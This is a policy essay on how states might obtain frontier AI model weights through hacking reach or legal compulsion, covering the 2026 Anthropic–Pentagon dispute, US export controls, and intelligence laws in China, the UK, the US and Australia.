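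The model in *20,000 In League Under the Sea* suggests a way to estimate reach. It links a legal jurisdiction to the companies subject to it, those companies to the hosting services they control, and those services to individual Tor relays. A user can assign a probability that control over one link gives control over the next. A similar chain could run from a state through a cloud provider to the disks that hold a developer's weights. The results would be only as good as the probabilities, and for most states nobody has the data to estimate them.

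### Would a second measure be too complicated?

Each new measure makes a framework harder to use. Five levels of hacking skill and five of reach make 25 combinations, and an auditor would need to check a company's defences against each one that applies. People might also argue about the scores. At Intel, assessors considered spies with dozens of combinations of money and skill, which added days or weeks to their assessments.

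Intel's solution was to keep the attributes but publish a short library of predefined attacker types. In one manufacturing project, the library cut the time for a risk assessment by an estimated 30%, largely because people no longer had to agree on definitions first. By 2016 it had grown only from 22 types to 23. This suggests that a framework with several attributes can stay manageable. However, the time saving is relative to having no library, so it does not show that eight attributes are as quick to use as one scale.

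A state's reach over a developer may also be easier to audit than its hacking skill. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes a Sandia report as saying that cyber security "tends to resist easy measurement". States conceal how well they can hack, while a developer can list its offices, data centres, cloud providers and major shareholders. Employees' relatives are harder to list, because a company may have no right to ask about them and the list would be useful to a hostile state. A government's willingness to use its powers is even harder to judge.

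RAND acknowledges that an overly flexible framework may leave an organisation insecure even if it follows the instructions, while an overly prescriptive one may distract the organisation from its own needs. A developer with servers in several countries has unusual needs of its own. Adding one rating for each country where it has a presence seems a small burden, at least for a company that already pays for security at SL3 or above.

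### A top level for the worst case

A developer could avoid the ranking problem by preparing for an imaginary attacker with the best hacking skill and the greatest reach of any real state. In the invented example, this attacker would have A's 0.30 and B's 0.25, for a combined risk of 47.5%. Cutting the risk from each route tenfold would lower the combined risk to 5.4%, and each real state's chance of success would be lower still. The logic is sound, and RAND reasoned similarly about criminals and insiders at SL3.

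SL5 already includes some of what this would require. RAND wants its rules on moving data to stop even people with approved access from carrying large amounts out of the room. Such a limit could work as well against someone acting under threat as against someone acting for money. But RAND exempts weights in production use from complete network isolation, and a company under government orders might be able to change the rules.

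Apart from its cost, a top level of this kind would not help an SL3 developer choose between better monitoring and moving a data centre when the developer can afford only one this year.

The worst case is also hard to define. For hacking, it is an attack by the world's best hackers, which is roughly the same for every developer, but for reach it depends on where the developer has its people, servers and owners. An assessor would therefore have to measure reach to find the worst case. The assessor could skip that step by assuming that some state has power over everyone at the company, but then any developer whose staff could copy the weights by acting together would fail.

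## The view that lawful government demands fall outside security

A developer that knew what every state could do to obtain its weights would still have to decide which of those actions count as attacks. The third view holds that a valid government order is never an attack, because officials acting within the law have a right to the weights. On this view, therefore, a company should not design its storage to prevent compliance with a court order.

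### Reasons to treat a valid order as legitimate

A company cannot choose which laws apply to it. Refusing an order under the Defense Production Act, which lets a US president direct private industry for national defence, can bring criminal penalties. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) expects an objecting company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. A judge would then decide, but the ruling would have no effect if the company's security team had made compliance impossible, even if the government had a good reason for its demand, such as finding out how a model had helped someone commit a crime.

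Planning to resist the courts could also provoke the government. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain. Part of the reasoning was that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The case concerned who may supply the Pentagon, not how a company stores its files. Still, if a model's refusals can count as a national security risk, officials could easily say the same of storage built to defeat court orders.

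The home state may also be the only body able to keep other states out. RAND expects developers to need the national security community's help to reach SL5. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI to nuclear materials and proposes that the government set hazard levels and that independent examiners work inside the companies. OpenAI, itself a developer, asks governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to require developers to secure the systems they control.

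A government that vets a developer's staff and inspects its storage will learn where the weights are and who can copy them. The developer can hardly accept this help while treating the government as an attacker. But a duty to protect the weights does not give the government a right to take them, just as an inspector who checks the locks at a nuclear plant has no right to the fuel.

### Why a lawful order can still do harm

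Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that obeying the law is not enough to make a government's use of AI safe. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his emails to the Pentagon and an essay he published in January 2026. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the existing laws. A government could therefore monitor Americans on a mass scale without breaking those laws, and a promise to use a model only lawfully would not prevent it. Amodei concluded that democracies need "bright red lines" of their own against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

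Amodei was writing about how the government uses a model, but the argument is stronger for weights. Officials who use a model under a contract depend on a company that can object, renegotiate or decline to supply the next version. Officials who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without the company's knowledge. Fewer people would then have to agree to an abuse. However, it may also be dangerous for a few executives to control a powerful model, and voters cannot remove them.

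A government can also get what it wants without issuing a valid order, by threatening a company. If the company gives in, there is no order for a court to review. Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon did not need to beat Anthropic in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. By the time he wrote, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

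A third objection is that every state considers its own demands lawful. A host state could pass a law that requires data centres to surrender AI models, then serve an order under it the next year. The order would be valid where the servers are. Anyone who holds that valid orders are never attacks must either accept that this one is not an attack or explain why only some states' laws count.

### What US authorities demanded in 2026

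Most of the evidence on how a home state treats its AI developers comes from the United States. No public evidence shows that any of the demands in this table required a developer to give its weights to the government, but the terms of the last demand are secret.

| Date in 2026 | What the government wanted | What the demand concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic accepts "all lawful uses" of Claude | Use |
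| 27 February to 3 March | Federal agencies and military contractors drop Anthropic | Exclusion of the company |
| 12 June | Anthropic gets a licence before it gives two models to any foreign national | Access, and movement of the weights |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits a new model to approved partners | Release |
| August onwards | Developers work with an unpublished framework | Release, as far as outsiders know |

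The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions on military use were contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The government could therefore do what the contract prohibited without obtaining the weights, but it wanted permission. Being able to run the model did not necessarily mean that the Pentagon could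 copy the file containing its weights.

On 24 February the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

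Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon blocked the measures as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. In Washington, a three-judge panel declined on 8 April to pause the parallel designation, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

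The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had imposed the penalties without a fair process. It found the government's behaviour inconsistent, since an order under the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

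Both rulings could still be overturned. Axios expected the government to appeal the August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

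### Could the Defense Production Act reach the weights?

Hegseth designated Anthropic without first carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein explains that the relevant part of the Act contains two powers. The first lets the government go to the front of the queue for a product a company already sells. Agencies use it regularly, and few people dispute it. Under the second, the president can make companies accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

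Much depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein considers two possible demands. The Pentagon could demand Claude without the contractual restrictions and argue that this is the same product on different terms. The Act's broad language might support this argument, but Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the retrained model would look much more like a new product, and companies can normally reject orders for "an item not supplied". Forced retraining could also raise free speech questions, since a court might treat decisions about a model's training as editorial choices.

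Rozenshtein does not discuss an order for the weights, but his distinction suggests how each side might argue. A developer that sells only access to its model could say that it does not supply the weights. The government could answer that the weights already exist, so nobody would have to make anything. If the government won, its own engineers could retrain the model, and it would not need to ask a court whether it can force a company to do so. An order for the weights might therefore be easier to defend than an order to retrain, and would give the government more.

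Two features of the Act would make such an order harder. The original 1950 law let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government would therefore have to present the transfer as a contract or an allocation. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before using these powers. A file that anyone can copy for almost nothing is not scarce in the usual sense, though the best model may have no substitute.

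Congress may narrow the powers further. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Most of the current Act was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August draft of a stopgap funding law. The law was signed in September and runs until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

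President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had earlier relied on the Act to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. It did not require them to hand over the weights.

### Limits on access and release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary security assessments of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Ten days later the Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, that cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the public got Fable 5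 back after 18 days.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

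Of the demands made in 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls concerned the weights most directly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that they covered transfers of the models as well as access to them, and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. They restricted who could receive the weights but did not require Anthropic to give them to the government. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Sending the weights abroad would much more clearly be an export. If a host state demanded the weights, a rule against sending them abroad could protect the developer by letting it answer that American law forbids the transfer, though the rule would not stop the state's police from seizing the servers.

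The government eased the restrictions through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He later withdrew the controls on both models. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI said the administration had requested this, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. A request carries no penalty, so it is not legal compulsion as defined here, although OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products for two weeks.

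These arrangements became more permanent. In early August the White House invited companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). By 13 October the administration had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, although the June executive order had rejected mandatory licensing. He says it is unknown which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until the administration publishes the framework, outsiders cannot rule out that it requires developers to give the government a copy of the weights. Testing a model before release does not normally require a copy, because testers can send the model questions through an interface.

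### Three tests for telling lawful demands from attacks

If some government demands are legitimate and others are not, a developer needs a way to tell them apart before it responds. One possible test is whether an independent court can refuse the demand. This matches many people's intuition that a wiretap authorised by a judge differs from soldiers in a data centre, but it works poorly for the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Independent judges could review both designations, so both would pass as lawful from the start, including the one that the California court struck down almost six months later. One court's ruling also may not settle a dispute. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, a Pentagon official insists that Anthropic is still a designated risk.

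Publicity is also an unreliable test of whether a government demand is lawful. The theory behind the test is that a government with a good legal case has no reason to hide its demand. But Trump and Hegseth posted the announcements of 27 February on social media, and the California court still found them unlawful. It concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, so the publicity was part of the pressure. Conversely, Commerce's letters about chip exports to China are secret, but few Americans would call them attacks on the companies that receive them.

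Publicity helps people challenge a demand. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Two days later, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, questioned this new use of export controls, and on 23 June one of Anthropic's customers sued. Both challenges would have been harder if the letter had stayed secret.

The third test accepts demands from the home state and treats those from any other state as attacks. It is simple and matches how a company might think about a foreign government. However, the soldiers who broke into Myanmar's data centres during the 2021 coup were the home state's army for any Myanmar company with servers there, so the test would count the break-in as a lawful demand. It would also treat a warrant from an independent court in an allied host state as an attack.

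Combining the tests avoids the worst of these errors. A developer could treat a demand as lawful if it comes from the home state, the developer is allowed to disclose it, and a court has heard the developer's objections before anything is handed over. The June order would fail, because no court had reviewed it when Anthropic had to comply. Secret orders issued under statutory powers would often fail too.

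For weights, the most important of these conditions is that a court hears the case before the company hands them over. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and sue at once. That works reasonably well when the government demands a service, because a judge can order the service to stop. If the company has already handed over its weights, a later ruling that the order was unlawful can't undo the transfer, because no court can recall every copy.

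## What intelligence laws and secret orders can make a company do

The law behind a demand determines whether a developer can object in court before handing anything over. Intelligence laws differ in who can issue an order, which companies must obey it, what it can require, what information it covers, whether the recipient may talk about it, and who reviews it. Legislators wrote many of these laws with phone calls, emails and customer records in mind, not model weights.

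China, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia all have intelligence laws that can compel companies to act. China's law is the most broadly worded. The other three countries' laws mostly concern communications and user data, but each still gives the state some ways to obtain weights.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China enacted its National Intelligence Law on 27 June 2017. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates Article 7 as "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", with the qualification "according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help. Other articles let officials question any individual, examine files, and commandeer buildings and communications equipment. Tanner points out that earlier laws, especially the Counterespionage Law of 2014, already gave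 officials most of those powers. The 2017 law added a duty to help them collect intelligence, whereas the older law had mainly required people to help stop spies.

The duty on individuals appears to bind only Chinese citizens. The duty on organisations has no such limit, so it may bind a foreign developer's Beijing office. The drafters removed the word "enterprises" from an earlier version, but Tanner doubted this would help companies much, since officials could still approach employees as individuals.

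Anyone who learns of secret intelligence work must keep it secret. A company can complain if an agency exceeds its authority, though perhaps only to the agency itself. The law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. Officials can detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and the law does not define how obstruction differs from failing to help.

A demand for a copy of a model's weights would easily fit this wording, because the law does not define "intelligence work" and includes economic development among the interests such work serves. Tanner adds that the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same month, gives officials more specific authority over company networks, including proprietary code. One corporate security specialist feared that officers could turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation.

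Later Chinese laws have widened the state's control over information. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that China's revised counter-espionage law had extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security interests. It also warned that China may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence services. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law added protection for "work secrets", a category below state secrets. If officials treated a model as related to national security, an engineer who sent its weights out of China might risk an espionage charge. A foreign developer that kept weights in China could therefore find it hard to remove them once a dispute began.

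### Does the text of the Chinese law matter?

Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended China's National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times against Western fears of Party influence. He read its duty to help as defensive, which would mean that a company might have to help expose a foreign spy but not help the state spy on others. A reply in The Diplomat, *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), points to the bloody history of asking ordinary citizens to defend the nation against unspecified threats.

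Tanner's broader reading has more support in the text, because the law's opening articles describe collecting open and secret information at home and abroad. Even a purely defensive duty could cover weights, since officials could say they needed to inspect a model for weaknesses or protect it from foreign thieves. The qualification "according to law" might narrow the duty on paper, but a company would need someone outside the agencies to enforce that limit before the company had to comply.

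A more fundamental objection is that the Communist Party could obtain the same cooperation without Article 7. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* gives this some support, describing the law as codifying existing practice and the intelligence agencies as supporting Party rule. If this is right, repealing the law would protect nobody. However, the drafters cared enough about the wording to soften it before the vote. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that Article 7 also changed how foreigners behaved, by leading the targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise all Chinese citizens and companies more closely.

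These positions lead to different risk assessments. A developer that accepts the broad reading would ask whether it has an organisation in China or Chinese citizens on its staff. One that accepts the narrow reading would worry less about demands unconnected with China's own security, and would want a Chinese lawyer ready to object to them. If Party power is what counts, legal advice about Article 7 has little value, and the developer should ask which people and property Chinese officials can reach.

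In each case, a company can protect the weights in much the same way, by making sure that the weights, the keys and anyone able to copy them stay outside China. The disagreement matters more for a Chinese citizen who works in London or San Francisco. The broad reading puts every such employee under a legal duty to help, which might tempt an employer to exclude them all from sensitive work. But if the pressure really comes from the state's hold over people, citizenship is a poor guide to who faces it, because some Chinese citizens have no family or property in China and no plans to return, and some colleagues with other passports have such ties.

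### British notices and Apple's encrypted backups

In the United Kingdom, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice requires a "relevant operator", a postal or telecommunications company defined broadly enough to include many online services, to keep or build the ability to carry out later warrants, but it does not itself authorise collection. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice first. The government does not publish notices, and recipients are under gagging orders, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains.

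The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature creates and stores encryption keys only on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read accounts that use it, even in response to a lawful request. After the Washington Post revealed the notice in February, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Computer Weekly later reported, citing a tribunal document, that the notice covered all data users stored on iCloud, not only accounts with the extra encryption. The document rested on "assumed facts", which let a tribunal hear legal arguments without the government confirming what happened.

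Apple took the Home Office to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). In April 2025 the tribunal refused, and let the public know who the parties were and which power was in dispute. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought a parallel claim with two individuals.

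Pressure from the United States then changed the demand more than the litigation did. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the reported new order concerned only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

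Throughout this time, Apple needed the British government's permission to discuss the matter with the US government. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President, but had barred it from giving Congress further detail. A secret order from a host state can therefore prevent a developer from explaining its position to legislators in its home state, who may be best placed to help.

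On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It concluded that confirming this would tell adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal (Carmichael and colleagues) heard part of the argument in public, part without the campaign groups, and part without either the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued for whoever was absent.

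The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, about two years after Apple removed the feature. Apple can restore the feature if it wins, but a developer that had already handed over its weights could not take them back, even if it won a similar case.

The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used for years to help catch criminals. A spokesperson also said the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. This is a reasonable argument for treating the notice as legitimate. But as far as outsiders can tell, Apple met the demand by removing a protection from all its British users, most of whom the police had no reason to investigate.

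Everything public about the Apple notices concerns user data, and a notice on its own would not oblige a developer to surrender weights. An equipment interference warrant under the same Act is a better fit, because it lets officials break into equipment to obtain communications or any other information, including a file of weights. Officials can also require telecommunications operators to help. They would still have to show that the warrant was necessary, for instance for national security or to prevent serious crime.

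The Apple case also suggests an indirect way for a state to obtain weights. Suppose a developer backs up its weights with a cloud provider that lets customers encrypt their data with keys only they hold. If a notice forced the provider to withdraw that option, the provider could read the backup unless the developer had encrypted it before uploading. The notice would not have to mention weights, and the gagging order would prevent the provider from explaining why it had withdrawn the option.

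### American orders and how often agencies use them

American law divides similar powers among several statutes, each with its own list of what officials can obtain. Several of these powers come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which also created a special court to oversee them. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives figures for 2025. The last column below is an interpretation of each power's wording, since no court has publicly applied any of them to model weights.

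| Power | Use in 2025 | What officials can obtain | Who approves it | Would weights fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letters | 8,865 letters with 29,203 requests | Phone, internet, credit and financial records | The FBI | No |
| FISA Section 702 | 349,823 targets | Communications of foreigners abroad | The court approves general rules each year | Perhaps, for a foreign developer that uses American services |
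| FISA surveillance and search orders | 278 orders for 606 targets | Communications and property connected with foreign powers and their agents | The court, for each order | Only if the target uses or holds the file |
| FISA business records orders | 3 orders | "Any tangible thing" in older cases, a few kinds of record in newer ones | The court, for each order | Unlikely since 2020 |

National security letters are the easiest of these for officials to use, because the FBI can issue one without asking a judge. But they cover only the kinds of records listed in statute. The FBI could use a letter to learn whom an engineer had phoned, but not to get the model the engineer worked on. Recipients can also challenge a letter in court. Tanner contrasts Chinese law with the many American lawsuits in which companies have contested these letters and their confidentiality clauses.

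The business records power once came much closer to covering weights. The version Congress passed in 2001 let the government ask the court to order the production of "any tangible thing" relevant to certain intelligence investigations, including documents and electronic records. That version expired in March 2020 for new investigations, unless they concern offences that began before then. For other new investigations, the government can get records only from carriers such as airlines, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and an AI developer is none of these. A revival of the 2001 wording would therefore matter to AI developers, even if Congress debated it only in terms of phone records.

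The remaining FISA orders depend on who the target is. To search property, the government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, owns or possesses the property. An American developer's own storage would not normally qualify, but a stolen copy on a foreign agent's rented server could. A surveillance order can direct a company to provide technical assistance. The FBI relied on a much older and more general law when it tried to make Apple write software in 2016.

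The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or facility to be watched.

Section 702 allows surveillance on a far larger scale. It had 291,824 targets in 2024, and the number rose by about 20% in 2025. The court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures for up to a year at a time. The government then chooses which foreigners abroad to target and issues directives requiring American service providers to help collect the targets' communications. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include almost any service provider "who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. A data centre operator would probably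 qualify, and an AI developer might too.

However, Section 702 covers targets' communications, not a provider's own files, so an American developer might have to supply a foreign customer's chats but not the model that produced them. A foreign developer is more exposed, because targets can be foreign organisations as well as individuals. If its engineers sent weights through an American service, or perhaps stored them there, the government might be able to collect the file as part of a target's communications. To do so, it would have to expect the account to yield foreign intelligence in a category that the court had approved, such as the one for foreign governments and related entities.

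Congress let Section 702 of FISA lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The FISA court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, so they remain valid until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives still bind providers. A provider can challenge a directive before the FISA court, which can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. Yahoo refused a directive during a similar lapse in 2008 and lost.

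In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to do so through the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the certifications expire.

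Ordinary criminal law may be a more direct route to weights than any of these intelligence powers. American investigators with a search warrant can make a cloud provider hand over a customer's stored files as evidence of a crime. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that a provider subject to American law must produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. The location of a server may therefore matter less than the nationality of the company that runs it. For example, an American warrant could reach the weights of a European developer that rents space in Frankfurt from an American cloud company, though a judge would first have to find probable cause. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments can send certain demands directly to American providers.

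### Australia's assistance notices

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 added powers to the Telecommunications Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The heads of police and security agencies can issue technical assistance notices, which require a company to give help it can already give. The Attorney-General can issue technical capability notices, which require a company to build something new. Agencies can also make requests that a company is free to refuse.

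The notices bind a wide range of communications providers, including foreign companies whose online services have users in Australia. They can require a company to remove electronic protection, supply technical information or install software. Unauthorised disclosure of a notice is a crime. No judge approves a notice in advance, but the official must consider whether the demand is reasonable and proportionate, and must normally consult the company first. A company that objects to a proposed capability notice can have a technical expert and a former judge assess it.

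This law does not clearly cover model weights. An agency might argue that an assistance notice is enough to obtain them, because they are arguably technical information about a service and the developer can already copy them. But the help has to serve purposes such as enforcing the law on serious crime or protecting national security, and a notice cannot replace a warrant where officials would otherwise need one.

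The Act's best-known safeguard would do little to help a developer resist a demand for its weights. It prohibits notices that would make a company build a systemic weakness into its encryption or other electronic protection. Parliament meant this to protect other users of the same product, and giving the government a single copy of the weights would not weaken anyone else's encryption.

Official publications also give only a partial view of how agencies use their powers. ACMA (2025), Australia's communications regulator, reports each year on the help that telecommunications companies give law enforcement and security agencies. The main headings of its 2024–25 report cover topics such as interception costs, disclosures of telecommunications data and data retention, but none is specifically about notices under the 2018 Act. Even a full count of notices would not show how many sought weights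 unless it described what each one required.

### Why a secret demand for weights might stay secret

The Apple notices concerned iCloud data, and ODNI's statistics have no category for weights, source code or signing keys. The closest well-documented American precedent is a 2013 order that made the email service Lavabit hand over an encryption key. No American demand on an AI developer in 2026 is known to have been for a copy of the weights.

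This absence is weak evidence that no such order exists. The Apple notice became public within weeks, but it led to a change that millions of customers could see. If a developer secretly copied its weights for a government, its customers would see no change. Fewer people would need to know, and those who did might face prosecution for talking. Even in Apple's case, with a leak, a lawsuit and comments from the US president, official confirmation took almost two years.

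The lack of public reports of orders for weights is stronger evidence that none were issued if such orders often leak. Suppose governments had issued five orders, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming public. The probability that all five remained secret would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These figures are invented, but they show why public silence is much stronger evidence against frequent demands to many companies than against one or two closely guarded ones.

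Governments may also have had little need for such orders, since they can already use and test models under agreements with developers. That would explain the lack of public reports of such orders without assuming that any were issued in secret, but it would not show what a government might do if a developer ended its agreement.

### A state's legal power varies with the developer

The legal record supports measuring compulsion separately from hacking ability, because a state's legal reach depends on the company. Britain could make demands of Apple because Apple serves British users. The second notice was reportedly narrower than the first because of American objections, though Britain's hacking ability had not changed. Section 702 similarly gives the American government access to foreigners' communications because so many foreigners use American companies.

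A separate measure would have to assess what each country's intelligence law covers, because giving the same score to every country that has one would miss the difference that matters most for weights. Britain, the United States and Australia have strong powers over user data, but their powers over a developer's weights are narrower or less certain. China's law does not distinguish between user data and weights.

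The view that lawful demands are not a security matter is strongest in the United States, where statutes list what officials can take and a court has refused an FBI request. It is much weaker in China, where a company has no clear way to suspend a demand. Britain falls between the two. A judicial commissioner approves each notice, but Apple had withdrawn its encryption long before a court could consider whether the demand was lawful.

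## Whether a company can make itself unable to comply

A company may have to obey a demand before a court rules on it, so some companies build systems that leave them with nothing useful to hand over. When tested by real demands, this approach worked well for Signal and badly for Lavabit. Apple's dispute with the FBI ended before a court could settle it.

### What Signal had to give

Signal is a messaging app that encrypts messages on users' devices, so the company never has the keys. It also avoids collecting most records of who talks to whom. Signal (2026) describes a grand jury subpoena from Washington, D.C., about 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and for another 24 the company held nothing from the relevant period. Signal supplied data on the remaining six.

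The subpoena asked only when each account was created and when it last connected. An earlier subpoena from California, which Signal published in 2021, also sought users' names, addresses and correspondence, but Signal could provide only those two dates. Signal takes the narrower request as a sign that investigators increasingly know how little user data it has.

Signal had little to disclose, but a court order still barred it from mentioning the subpoena for a year, until the American Civil Liberties Union secured a change in late 2025. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight demands published between 2016 and November 2026. The list is good evidence about ordinary requests for stored data, but not about secret orders to change the software, which Signal could not publish.

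### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit was an American email service with an estimated 400,000 or more users. It encrypted paying subscribers' stored mail so that, in theory, only they could read it. A second layer of encryption protected data travelling between users and Lavabit's servers, and Lavabit held the private keys to that layer.

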